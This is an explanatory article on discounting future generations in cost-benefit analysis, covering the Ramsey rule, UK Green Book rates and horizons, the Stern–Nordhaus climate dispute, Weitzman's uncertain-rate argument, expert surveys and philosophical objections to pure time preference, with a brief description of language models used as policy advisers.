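# Discounting of future generations in AI-assisted policy analysis and advice

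## What does discounting do in a policy analysis?

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it occurs. Governments discount whenever they compare policies whose effects spread over many years, and the yearly percentage by which they reduce later effects is called the social discount rate. The choice of rate makes a modest difference over five or ten years, but over a century it can determine whether effects on people not yet born noticeably change the total. Economists and philosophers have argued about the right rate for about a hundred years, and their argument now also matters for AI language models, because officials can ask these models to draft or check the same calculations.

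Discounting is one step in cost-benefit analysis, which means adding up a policy's costs and benefits in money so that officials can compare the options. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, analysts set out what would happen with and without a proposal and put a money value on as many of the differences as they can, from construction costs to longer lives and lower emissions. They remove inflation, discount each year's figure and add up the results. Total discounted benefits minus total discounted costs is the net present value, and the first total divided by the second is the benefit-cost ratio. Analysts describe in words any effects they cannot sensibly price, such as those on national security, and ministers are supposed to weigh these alongside the figures. The discount rate is therefore applied to every priced effect,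 but it does not settle a decision alone.

### Present value

The present value of a future benefit is what the analysis counts it as being worth today. If B is the benefit, r the discount rate and t the number of years until the benefit arrives, then

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

Discounting is compound interest in reverse. At 3%, £100 today grows to £103 in a year, so £103 due in a year has a present value of £100. In the Green Book's example, which uses a rate of 3.5%, £1,000 of benefits in year 5 has a present value of £842.

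The exponent t does the damage over long periods. Take a benefit of £1 million that arrives in 100 years, and suppose that securing it costs £40,000 now:

| Discount rate | Present value of £1 million in 100 years | Net present value after the £40,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | £249,000 | +£209,000 |
| 3% | £52,000 | +£12,000 |
| 5.5% | £4,700 | −£35,300 |
| 7% | £1,150 | −£38,850 |

The same project is well worth funding at a discount rate of 1.4%, marginal at 3% and not worth funding at 5.5%. Raising the rate fivefold, from 1.4% to 7%, divides the present value of its distant benefit by more than 200. For a £1,000 benefit only five years away, the same increase lowers the present value from about £933 to £713.

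The UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) records an exchange about this effect from September 2026. An opposition MP asked how a change in the UK's discount rate would alter the total cost of the country's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the islands. The Foreign Office minister replied that the payments were still £101 million a year in today's money, and that only the rate used to calculate their present value had changed. By a rough calculation, the 99 payments add up to £10 billion, with a present value of about £2.8 billion at a flat 3.5% and about £3.2 billion at a flat 3%. A lower rate gives more weight to distant costs and benefits alike, and because the distant effects here are costs, it makes the agreement look more expensive.

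Discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation. Analysts remove general price rises first, so a 3% discount rate reduces the value of a future pound that buys as much as a pound today.

### The Ramsey rule

To set a discount rate such as 3%, many governments and most climate economists start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a society ought to save. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the UK Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) derive the formula from a simple trade between dates.

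Suppose the government takes a small sum p from people today so that people t years from now receive a sum b. The loss is p times the value of an extra pound to people now, and the gain is b times its value to people then. The most the government should take is the p at which the loss equals the gain, and that p is the present value of b.

Two assumptions turn this into a formula. One is that an extra pound loses value as people get richer, at a speed that economists call the elasticity of marginal utility and write μ. If a person consumes c, an extra pound is worth c^(−μ) to them. With μ = 1, a pound counts half as much for someone twice as rich; with μ = 2 it counts a quarter as much. The other is that society may care less about welfare merely because it comes later, at a yearly rate δ, the rate of pure time preference. Writing c₀ for consumption per person today and cₜ for consumption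 per person in year t, the break-even trade is

p × c₀^(−μ) = b × e^(−δt) × cₜ^(−μ)

If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then cₜ = c₀ × e^(gt), and the equation reduces to

p = b × e^(−(δ + μg)t)

That is the same as discounting b at a constant rate r, where

r = δ + μg

(The exponential form compounds continuously and not once a year, which hardly matters: Freeman and Groom note that 2.5% in one form is 2.532% in the other.)

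An invented example shows how much each part contributes. With δ at 1%, μ at 1.5 and g at 2%, r = 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%. After a century of 2% growth, people are about 7.4 times as rich as today, and an extra pound is worth about 5% as much to them. This alone reduces the £1 million benefit to roughly £50,000. Pure time preference then reduces that by nearly two thirds, to about £18,000.

A different calibration, with δ at zero and μ at 2, also gives 4%, so every present value is the same. If growth stopped, however, the first calibration would give 1% and the second zero. If consumption per person shrank by 1% a year, the first would give −0.5%, so a pound for the poorer people of the future would count for more than a pound today. Freeman and Groom see no reason in principle to rule out such negative rates.

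The derivation rests on strong assumptions. It treats the whole population as one person who consumes the average amount, takes the growth rate as known with certainty for ever, and assumes the project is too small relative to the economy to alter growth. People in 2126 may be richer on average while those whom a particular policy harms are poor. Freeman and Groom would handle that by giving extra weight to poorer people's pounds when valuing the benefit, leaving the discount rate unchanged. On their preferred figure of μ = 1.25, a pound for someone on half the income counts 2.4 times as much. A member of one of their expert panels said, "You can believe in the Ramsey Framework without believing in the Ramsey Rule." Freeman and Groom treat the rule as a useful estimate that analysts should check against other evidence.

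### Four reasons for one number

People who say that they discount the future may have quite different things in mind, and a single percentage hides which.

Growth justifies the μg term, so the term applies to money only as far as later people really are richer. It does not obviously apply to things that keep their value as incomes rise. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force in February 2026, set a 1.5% discount rate for effects on health and life, when the standard rate was 3.5%, on the ground that an extra year of life is worth no less to a rich person than to a poor one.

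Uncertainty is a separate reason to value a future benefit less. If a benefit has only an even chance of arriving, the direct adjustment is to halve it before discounting, but some analysts raise the discount rate instead. Freeman and Groom give the formula for converting one adjustment into the other. Halving a benefit in year 100 is equivalent to adding about 0.7 percentage points to the rate, while halving one in year 10 is equivalent to adding about 7. An analyst who adds a fixed allowance for risk to the rate is therefore assuming that the risk builds up steadily over time. That may be true of a project that slowly becomes obsolete, but it is false of one that either works at the outset or never does.

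On this view, the discount rate should reflect some kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary public project brings most of its benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them less, so it should have a higher rate. Pandemic preparedness helps most when things are going badly, so it should have a lower one.

Another reason to discount is that money can earn a return in the meantime. At 3%, a fund of £52,000 grows to £1 million in a century. If a government could give the people of 2126 £1 million by setting that sum aside now, it would be odd to pay £100,000 for a project that gives them the same thing. This argument doesn't depend on caring less about those people, but it does depend on someone keeping the fund invested for 100 years and then paying it to them. If no one will, the fund is not a real alternative to the project.

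Pure time preference (δ) is the only part of the discount rate that gives welfare less weight because it comes later. Ramsey thought δ should be zero, and whether he was right is an ethical question that growth forecasts cannot settle. Official terms tend to blur the difference between δ and the rest of the rate. The UK called its 3.5% rate the "social time preference rate", but by the Treasury's breakdown only 0.5 percentage points of it were pure time preference. Another 2 points came from expected growth and 1 from an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risk.

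### Social preferences or market returns

Analysts can set a discount rate in two broad ways. One starts from a view of what makes society better off over time, usually through the Ramsey rule, and gives a social time preference rate. The other starts from what money earns elsewhere, in government bonds or private investment, and gives a rate based on social opportunity cost. The UK used opportunity cost until 2003 and has used time preference since, according to HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025).

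The case for market returns is partly practical. Anyone can look up a bond yield, whereas δ and μ are unobservable and somebody has to choose them. The economist Deborah Lucas, whom Freeman and Groom quote at length, objects that using rates built from models leaves an important part of the decision to analysts with little accountability. Another argument is consistency, which Freeman and Groom illustrate with a government bond that costs £92.21 when the market yield is 5%. Discounted at the UK's 3.5%, its remaining payments are worth £104.45. On paper, the government could create £12.24 of social value by buying back the bond, and could repeat this with other bonds, without undertaking any project. Taken far enough, the same reasoning implies that the government should nationalise every company in the country.

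However, market rates reflect the preferences of today's investors under today's taxes and regulations. They also vary considerably. On 31 March 2026, the Bank of England's estimates of inflation-adjusted yields ranged from −0.48% for the shortest bonds to 2.17% at 25 years, and such yields were negative for much of the 2010s. The estimates stop at 40 years, so bond prices provide no rate for a policy's effects in 2126. The people affected then also cannot trade in today's market.

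In Freeman and Groom's survey of 109 academics, officials and others, 68% favoured basing the UK discount rate on social preferences, 10% favoured market returns and 22% were unsure. Freeman and Groom also favour social preferences, but they check the resulting rate against market evidence. The two were close for 2026, when their adjusted Ramsey estimate for a risk-free benefit was 1.875% and the market figure was slightly above 2%. This agreement is less informative for a hundred-year policy, because small differences in the rate compound and the market figure does not cover that long a period.

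### The time horizon

An analysis can also leave out future effects without discounting them. The time horizon is the last year whose effects the analyst counts, and later effects get a weight of zero. HM Treasury sets standard horizons of 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing buildings and 10 for regulations and most other proposals. It tells analysts working on nuclear waste, vaccination or climate change to agree a longer horizon with it, and since 2018 the limit has been 125 years. With a 60-year horizon, the £1 million benefit in year 100 is worth nothing even at a discount rate of zero.

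How much a cut-off matters depends on the rate. For a policy that yields the same benefit every year for ever, these are the shares of the total present value that fall beyond each horizon:

| Discount rate | Beyond 10 years | Beyond 60 years | Beyond 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 87% | 43% | 18% |
| 3% | 74% | 17% | 2% |
| 7% | 51% | 2% | 0.02% |

At a 7% discount rate, ending an infrastructure appraisal at year 60 makes little difference, because discounting has already removed almost all the value after that. At 1.4%, the same cut-off discards over two fifths of the value. A government that lowers its discount rate for the sake of later generations but keeps its old horizons therefore gives them less weight than the new rate implies. The UK cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in 2026 (University of York, 2026). The problem there is greatest for regulations, where a standard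 ten-year horizon leaves out most of the value of any lasting benefit.

### Language models as advisers

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's billions of internal numerical settings until it predicts well across an enormous body of text, including economics papers, government manuals and arguments about climate policy. People, or other models standing in for them, then judge which of several replies is better, and further training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Here, an AI adviser means a language model that a policy team uses for its work. It may summarise evidence, build spreadsheets, draft business cases, check someone else's figures or recommend an option to a minister. Only some of these tasks come with an official discount rate and time horizon. If an official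 asks whether a flood barrier is worth its cost without specifying either, the answer will still depend on both.

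## Why did Stern and Nordhaus reach different answers on climate policy?

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs money now, but most of the benefit goes to people who will live generations later, so climate policy is unusually sensitive to the discount rate. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then the UK's finance minister, asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change to guide policy. Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank and head of the UK's Government Economic Service. Ackerman (2007) remarked in *Debating Climate Economics* that nothing in that background suggested Stern would break with the mainstream.

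The Stern Review, published in late 2006, estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year, for ever, and that avoiding most of the harm would cost about 1% of output a year. It recommended cutting emissions by about 3% a year, starting almost immediately, until the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere levelled off at about 550 parts per million. The concentration was then about 430, up from 280 before the Industrial Revolution.

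William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, had used DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model, to argue for modest emissions cuts at first and much deeper ones later in the century. DICE links economic growth to emissions, emissions to warming, and warming to lost output, then searches for the path of emissions cuts that gives the highest total discounted welfare. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus traced Stern's case for extreme immediate action to a near-zero δ combined with a particular choice of μ.

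Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reviewed the dispute in the same issue, in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). He wrote that on the gradual path most climate economists favoured, the concentration would pass 600 parts per million within a century, with warming of about 2.5°C and still rising. On Stern's path, warming would be about 2°C after a century and would eventually stop at about 3°C.

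### The two sets of values

Both men used the Ramsey rule, r = δ + μg, with different numbers in it:

| | δ | μ | g | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5% |

Stern's δ of 0.1% accounts for the chance that humanity does not survive. He otherwise gave people's welfare the same weight whenever they live. His μ of 1 means that losing 1% of consumption hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. His growth rate of 1.3% is a long-run average.

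Nordhaus chose δ and μ together so that DICE would reproduce the returns investors earn on capital. The model calculates growth as it runs, so his discount rate changes over time. Growth of about 2% a year, roughly what he expected in the early decades, gives a discount rate of 5.5%.

Climate damage a century from now has more than fifty times the present value at Stern's discount rate that it has at Nordhaus's. That difference is large enough that they could have agreed on every physical fact about the climate and still given opposite advice.

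### Changing one value at a time

Weitzman devised a simple exercise that turns a discount rate into a decision. Suppose the world can give up 1% of its output now to prevent a loss of 5% of output a century from now. Output grows at rate g in the meantime, so 5% of it becomes a larger sum of money every year, while discounting shrinks that sum at rate r. What matters is the difference between them, and the benefit for each £1 of cost is

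5 × e^(−100(r − g)), where r − g = δ + (μ − 1)g

The table starts from each man's values and swaps in one of the other's at a time.

| Values | Discount rate | Present value of £1 million in 100 years | Benefit per £1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's own | 1.4% | £249,000 | £4.52 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's δ | 2.8% | £63,000 | £1.12 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's μ | 2.7% | £70,000 | £1.23 |
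| Stern's, with Nordhaus's g | 2.1% | £125,000 | £4.52 |
| Nordhaus's own | 5.5% | £4,700 | £0.15 |
| Nordhaus's, with Stern's δ | 4.1% | £18,000 | £0.61 |
| Nordhaus's, with Stern's μ | 3.5% | £32,000 | £1.12 |
| Nordhaus's, with Stern's g | 4.1% | £18,000 | £0.30 |

Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points, and δ accounts for 1.4 of them. The shares due to μ and g depend on which rate one starts from, because the Ramsey rule multiplies the two together. Replacing Stern's μ with Nordhaus's raises the rate by 1.3 points, while replacing Nordhaus's with Stern's lowers it by 2. The same swaps for g change the rate by 0.7 and 1.4 points. Averaged over the two directions, δ accounts for about a third of the gap, μ about two fifths and g about a quarter. So roughly two thirds of the gap does not come from counting welfare for less because it comes later.

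In the last column, Stern's policy is still worthwhile with either one of Nordhaus's ethical parameters, but only just. With both, it fails, returning about 30p per £1. Growth makes no difference while μ is 1, because a fixed share of output then has almost the same present value in any century. Weitzman thought this unfairly favoured acting early.

Starting from Nordhaus's parameters, adopting Stern's μ is enough to justify the policy, but adopting Stern's δ is not. So persuading Nordhaus only to treat all generations equally would not have changed his advice. Nordhaus made the same point with DICE. When he set δ at 0.1% and raised μ to about 3 to keep the model in line with market returns, it again produced the gradual path.

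Weitzman acknowledged that the exercise is crude. It ignores all damage after the first century, when much of the warming Stern feared would still be under way. It also uses Stern's estimates of damage and cost, which Weitzman thought too favourable to Stern. Most studies put the damage at 0 to 3% of output, and cutting emissions might cost double Stern's figure or more. With damage of 3% and a cost of 2%, the policy still returns £1.36 per £1 spent under Stern's values of δ and μ, but replacing either one with Nordhaus's value brings the return below £1.

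### Ethics or observed behaviour

Economists call Stern's approach prescriptive because he started from what he thought a society ought to do, and Nordhaus's descriptive because he started from how people save and invest. The labels come from a chapter by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues in a 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The disagreement is about as old as climate economics. Weitzman pointed out that William Cline had reached Stern's conclusion in 1992, using a discount rate of 1.5%, and that Nordhaus had answered him much as he later answered Stern.

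Stern treated the choice of δ as an ethical decision, and he saw no good reason to favour people merely for living earlier. In a postscript to the Review, his team pointed out that with no growth and a δ of 1.5%, a grandparent would be telling a grandchild that consumption deserves less than half the weight if it comes fifty years later.

Nordhaus had two main reasons for using market evidence. The first was opportunity cost. If a climate programme earns 2.3% a year and the same money could earn 3% elsewhere, the other investment would leave people a century from now better off. The second was democratic. Market returns reflect the choices of millions of savers, while a δ chosen on principle reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the report. Nordhaus accused Stern's team of "Government House utilitarianism", a reference to colonial administrators who decided what was good for everyone else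 and imposed it.

Stern replied that Nordhaus could not get the information he wanted from markets. People saving for retirement weigh their own later years against their present ones, so their choices reveal little about what they think they owe to strangers in 2150. The IPCC's 2014 report concluded that the opportunity-cost argument could not apply because no safe asset lasts as long as the effects of climate change.

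These objections show that market rates may be wrong for the purpose, but not that the right rate is lower. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wealthy people do most of the saving, so interest rates barely reflect the preferences of the poor, who have more urgent uses for money now. Giving their preferences more weight might push the rate up. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the discount rate in the Stern Review*, doubted that market rates carry much ethical authority, but also warned against rates chosen by elites or "philosopher kings".

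Using market evidence also requires judgement, because there are many market returns to choose from. Weitzman put the long-run return, after inflation, at about 1% a year on short-term US government debt and about 7% on shares. Cline could cite the 1% to support his low rate. Nordhaus argued that investors demand the higher return for bearing the risks of the wider economy, and that a climate project carries those risks too. Both rates are descriptive, and over a century the choice between them matters more than the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates.

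### The trouble with μ = 1

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, criticised Stern on ethical grounds. He largely accepted a δ close to zero but argued that μ = 1 reflects too little concern about inequality. He illustrated this by asking how much a society with Stern's values should save.

Weitzman used a version of the same test. Suppose a family earns a return r on its wealth and saves a fraction s of its income. Its wealth and consumption then grow at rate s × r. Putting that growth rate into the Ramsey rule and rearranging gives the fraction it ought to save:

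s = (r − δ) / (μr)

With a return of 4%, Stern's values imply that people alive today should save 97.5% of their income so that their richer descendants can have more. Raising μ to 2 lowers the savings rate to about 49%, and raising it to 3 lowers it to about 33%. No society saves close to 97.5% of its income, and Dasgupta thought no society should.

The test is harsher than it looks, however, because its formula assumes that all growth comes from saving. Much growth comes from better technology, as Weitzman noted in his review, so people would get richer even with far less saving. Once technology is included, Stern's values imply a saving rate that is high but not absurd. This weakens the objection about saving but doesn't answer Dasgupta's ethical objection about how much an extra pound for someone rich should count.

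A person who cares more about inequality will choose a higher μ. If growth continues, later generations will be richer, so a higher μ raises the discount rate and reduces what people today should do for them. Concern for the poor supports doing more for future generations only where climate change would leave some future people poorer than those who would pay to prevent it.

To show what Stern's values imply, Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate system that reduces consumption by 0.1% every year, starting in 2200 and continuing forever. Under those values, people today should give up more than half of one year's consumption to remove it.

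### An uncertain rate

Weitzman disagreed with Stern's parameters but thought that his low rate might be close to right for distant effects. His argument starts from not knowing who is correct. Suppose there is an even chance that the right rate is 6%, his own summary of what most economists would choose, and an even chance that it is Stern's 1.4%. The obvious compromise is the average, 3.7%, but averaging the rates is a mistake. What an analyst multiplies a future benefit by is the discount factor, e^(−rt), so the analyst should average the factors:

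| Possible rate | Present value of £1 in 100 years | After weighting by one half |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | £0.0025 | £0.0012 |
| 1.4% | £0.2466 | £0.1233 |
| Total | | £0.1245 |

A single rate that gives £0.1245 over a century is about 2.1%, far closer to Stern's figure than to his critics'. Almost all of the total, 99%, comes from the case in which Stern is right, because at 6% the benefit has practically vanished. In general, if rate rᵢ is correct with probability pᵢ, the effective rate for year t is

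r(t) = −ln(Σ pᵢ e^(−rᵢt)) / t

For these two rates, the effective rate starts at 3.7%, falls to about 3.4% over ten years and about 1.7% over two hundred, and keeps falling towards 1.4%, the lower of the two. This declining discount rate doesn't require anyone to change their ethical views or to have much confidence in Stern. If he has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the effective rate over a century is still about 3.6%.

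The economist Christian Gollier found a puzzle in this reasoning. Over a century, £1 invested today grows to about £403 at 6% and about £4 at 1.4%. The average is £204, which corresponds to a rate of 5.3%, so the same uncertainty now supports using a high rate. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed, in joint work, that the effective rate should decline towards the lowest possible value, provided that the uncertainty is lasting and each outcome is weighted by how much an extra pound is worth in it. If the rate only fluctuates from year to year, high and low years largely cancel out and the effect is much weaker.

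Weitzman's even odds covered both doubt about what capital will earn in 2100 and doubt about whether people in 2100 matter as much as people today. A probability is a natural way to express the first, since nobody knows what the return will be. The second is a moral disagreement, and giving each side a probability is itself a controversial way to settle it.

He made a similar calculation about risk. If climate damage grows in step with the economy, the 7% return on shares is the right rate for valuing its prevention. He thought much of the damage would not follow the economy, because warming mostly harms farming, coasts and natural landscapes, while technology drives growth in things like computing and medicines. Giving the 7% and the 1% equal weight in the same way produces an effective rate of 1.7% over a century. He did not defend the equal weights, but he showed how easily a plausible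 assumption about risk produces a rate close to Stern's. He wanted economists to treat emissions cuts mainly as insurance against a small chance of ruinous warming, rather than start with the choice between 1.4% and 5.5%.

### What experts recommend

Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed economists about discounting. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. In both surveys, the researchers asked people who had published on the subject what rate they would recommend for effects more than 100 years away.

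| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | 627 | 46 |
| Replied | 197 | 29 |
| Median long-run discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Mean long-run discount rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Median δ | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Median μ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Median weight on ethical considerations, as against market evidence | 70% | 80% |

Respondents also gave a range of rates they would be comfortable recommending. The range included 2% for 77% of the economists and for all but one of the philosophers who answered. Support fell quickly at higher rates.

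Only 15 of the 29 philosophers gave any numbers, and 11 gave a discount rate. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups' rates, but with so few philosophers' rates to compare, it could have detected only a large one. Many of those who gave no number objected to the exercise itself. One wrote that nobody could split the weight between ethics and market evidence, because what justice requires depends on facts about markets and growth.

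The two groups can arrive at about 2% by different routes because their differences offset each other. Philosophers are less willing to discount welfare for coming later, so their δ is lower. Their median μ is higher, so they give less weight to gains for people who will be richer. With growth of 1.7% a year, the median parameters give almost exactly the same rate:

- Economists: 0.5% + 1 × 1.7% = 2.2%
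- Philosophers: 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.7% = 2.2%

Their agreement therefore depends on growth. If consumption per person grows by 3% a year, the philosophers' parameters give a discount rate of 3.8% and the economists' give 3.5%. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the rates would be about −1.2% and −0.5%. In that case, which climate policy is meant to prevent, the philosophers' rate would justify greater sacrifices by the present generation than the economists' would.

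Nesje and colleagues put each group's median δ and μ into a version of DICE updated with newer climate science and damage estimates. With either set of values, the model gave warming of about 1.4°C by 2100. The social cost of carbon, the total harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, was $227 in 2020 with the economists' values and $219 with the philosophers'. Both results support the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

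However, no philosopher held that pair of median values, so Nesje and colleagues also ran the model separately for each respondent and took the median result. This lowered the social cost of carbon to $130 for economists and $112 for philosophers, with warming reaching about 1.8°C. The philosophers' median path came from three respondents who all chose a δ of zero and a μ of 2. Support for a 2°C limit is therefore more robust than support for 1.5°C, though only six of the ten philosophers who gave both parameters ended up below 2°C.

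### The dispute since 2020

Stern has moved further away from defending a particular discount rate. His team had already said in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007) that their case rested mainly on detailed evidence of physical harm, such as rising seas and extreme weather, and only secondarily on a model that adds up the effects over centuries. In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2021), Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor rejected models like DICE as a guide to how much warming to accept. They argued that these models concentrate on how much the present should sacrifice for the future and largely assume away catastrophic risks. They took Nordhaus's 2018 finding that the best balance of costs and benefits allows more than 3°C of warming by 2100 as evidence against the method.

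Stern and colleagues preferred what they call a guardrail approach, in which governments first choose a temperature limit that avoids the worst damage, then check that the cost of staying within it is acceptable. This reduces the role of the discount rate but cannot remove it. Whether a cost is acceptable depends on the benefit, and much of the benefit of a temperature limit arrives after 2100. A government that discounted it at 7% would find it hard to accept any large cost. They also argued that the cost of meeting the targets had fallen substantially. If so, people with quite different discount rates could support the same limit.

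Nordhaus has moved some way towards stronger action. In 2024 he and Lint Barrage published an updated version of DICE, in which the recommended warming fell below 3°C and the social cost of carbon rose sharply. According to the Cato Institute article, his preferred discount rate in this work is 4.5%, a percentage point lower than in 2007 but still about twice what the typical expert in either survey recommended.

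The article, from the winter of 2025–26, compares that figure with the 2% that the Biden administration used to estimate the social cost of carbon at $190 a tonne. Both figures start from the same inflation-adjusted returns on US government bonds, but they differ because Nordhaus and the administration's economists treated risk and uncertainty differently. The article suggests that ethical views may guide such technical choices, so that a rate presented as a market fact includes a judgement about future people. It recommends that officials state that judgement openly. It also criticises President Trump's January 2025 order that US agencies stop considering the social cost of carbon at all.

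Freeman and Groom's 2026 review for the UK Treasury leaned towards Stern's method, and Deborah Lucas's complaint about unaccountable analysts is close to the one Nordhaus made against Stern in 2007. Although the dispute over method continues, the discount rates are now much closer. The review's Ramsey and market rates were both near 2%, whereas Stern's and Nordhaus's rates were more than four percentage points apart.

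## Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

The philosophers in the expert surveys favoured a lower δ than the economists did. Because δ applies to welfare itself, people who disagree about it disagree about how much later people matter, even if they expect the same economic growth. Broome's *Discounting the Future* considers only plans that governments make on behalf of the public. A government that discounts welfare over a century is mostly trading some people's welfare against other people's, whereas someone who takes a short holiday this year instead of a longer one next year is trading off her own.

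### The case for equal weight

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that the time at which people live "cannot affect the value of [their] happiness from a universal point of view". Frank Ramsey agreed in his 1928 paper on saving, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on weak imagination. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) compares two lives that are identical except for the date of birth. At a δ of 2% a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts half as much as one that begins today.

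According to the principle philosophers call universalizability, a moral judgement may treat people differently only because of some morally relevant property. Being born later does not seem to be such a property, whereas being richer is, because an extra pound benefits a rich person less.

Derek Parfit, in *The Further Future* (1983), tested the alternative on deaths from escaped radiation. If analysts discount deaths at 5% a year, N deaths in t years count as N / 1.05^t deaths today. A billion deaths count as one when 1.05^t equals a billion, which gives

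t = ln(1,000,000,000) / ln(1.05) = 20.72 / 0.0488 ≈ 425 years

Parfit put the date at 400 years, when the exact figure is about 300 million deaths, but his point does not depend on the difference. Lower rates delay the same result:

| Yearly discount on deaths | One death today equals 2 deaths in | 1,000 deaths in | A billion deaths in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 142 years | 425 years |
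| 1.5% | 47 years | 464 years | 1,392 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 694 years | 2,083 years |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 6,911 years | 20,734 years |

Hardly anyone defends a δ of 5%. The example works best against analysts who apply to lives a discount rate that is meant for money and mostly reflects economic growth. But under any constant rate above zero, one death today outweighs any given number of deaths far enough in the future. Rules on nuclear waste avoid this. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) that requiring a very low chance of a leak over 10,000 years makes sense only with almost no discounting.

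Someone may find a treatment within the next 400 years, so deaths that far off are less certain. Parfit agreed that this lowers the number of deaths to expect, but he denied that it gives any reason to count a death for less if the prediction is correct. The same goes for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. Chichilnisky and colleagues weight each generation's welfare by the probability that the generation exists, which they call extinction discounting. Stern's 0.1% is a rate of this kind.

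The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out a further argument against time preference. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that nobody else is affected. The later life seems the better outcome, since it is better for her and worse for no one. But if the rate of pure time preference (δ) is 1% a year, a century's delay cuts the weight of her welfare by almost two thirds, and the later life counts as much worse. Policies almost never move one person's life between centuries, so a defender of time preference could accept this result with little practical effect.

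The other argument concerns the past. If the discount applies in both directions, deaths long ago were worse than deaths now. At 1% a year, one death in 1626 counts for more than 50 in 2026. If the discount applies only to the future, judgements of the same policy can change over time. For example, a policy might reduce welfare by one unit in 2026 and increase it by two units in 2126. At 1%, the two units count as 0.74 in 2026, so the government rejects the policy. In 2126 the government no longer discounts either date, and it regrets the refusal, although it has learned nothing new and could have predicted the regret. Greaves considers this less serious than making a plan that one expects to abandon, because by 2126 the decision is long past.

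### How much can the present owe?

The best-known argument for a positive δ is that a zero δ would require people to save too much. Ramsey found that his own rule, without discounting, required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow used the simplest version of Ramsey's model, in which output depends only on accumulated capital and each unit of capital earns the same return, r. In this model, the right share of income to save is (r − δ) / (μr), the formula that Weitzman and Dasgupta used against Stern. With δ at zero, the share becomes 1/μ. The estimates available to Arrow put μ at 1.5 or less, which implies that each generation should save at least two thirds of its income.

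Arrow found this "incredible and unacceptable" and concluded that δ must be positive. He tentatively suggested 1%. With μ at 1.5 and growth between 1.2% and 2%, that gives a discount rate of roughly 3% to 4%.

However, a δ of 1% does little to solve the problem. If capital returns 4% and μ is 1.5, the formula still implies that people should save half their income. Reducing that to a quarter requires a δ of 2.5%, well above what Arrow or most of the surveyed experts would accept. Raising μ and allowing for better technology, which weakened the same objection to Stern's values, work at least as well as raising δ.

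Greaves compares the argument with a familiar complaint about utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare. Utilitarianism seems to require rich people to give most of their money to the poor, which many people think is too demanding. Saving for later generations is even harder to justify, because it usually means poorer people giving to richer ones. But that objection is about inequality, which μ already accounts for.

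Tyler Cowen and Parfit, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), distinguished how much welfare is worth from how much people are obliged to do about it. A father who saves his own child before two strangers need not think that the strangers' lives are worth less. If the worry is that the present generation would have to sacrifice too much, the obvious remedy is to limit its sacrifice. Time preference also counts people in 2200 for less than people in 2100, even when choosing between them requires no sacrifice from the present generation.

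### Favouring one's own generation

Arrow made a more careful proposal, drawn partly from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On this view, people have obligations to everyone but may also give their own interests extra weight. Each generation could count its own welfare fully and all later welfare for somewhat less, giving 2200 the same weight as 2100. Arrow cited a 1994 survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues in which people gave returns in 100 years only slightly more weight than returns in 200. A constant δ of 1% would make the earlier returns count 2.7 times as much as the later ones.

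A single drop in weight after the present generation is not a constant yearly rate. Arrow connected the two by treating saving as a game, following Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak:

1. The present generation values its children and grandchildren equally, so it wants its children to save a lot for the grandchildren.
2. The children will favour themselves and save less than that.
3. The present generation expects this, and takes it into account when deciding how much to leave.
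4. Every later generation faces the same choice, so the economy follows roughly the path that some constant discount rate would produce.

This result explains how a society might behave as though it discounted later welfare year by year. It does less to justify such discounting, because every generation in the game would like its successors to save more than they do. A government could equally take the result as a reason to protect long-term funds from later governments.

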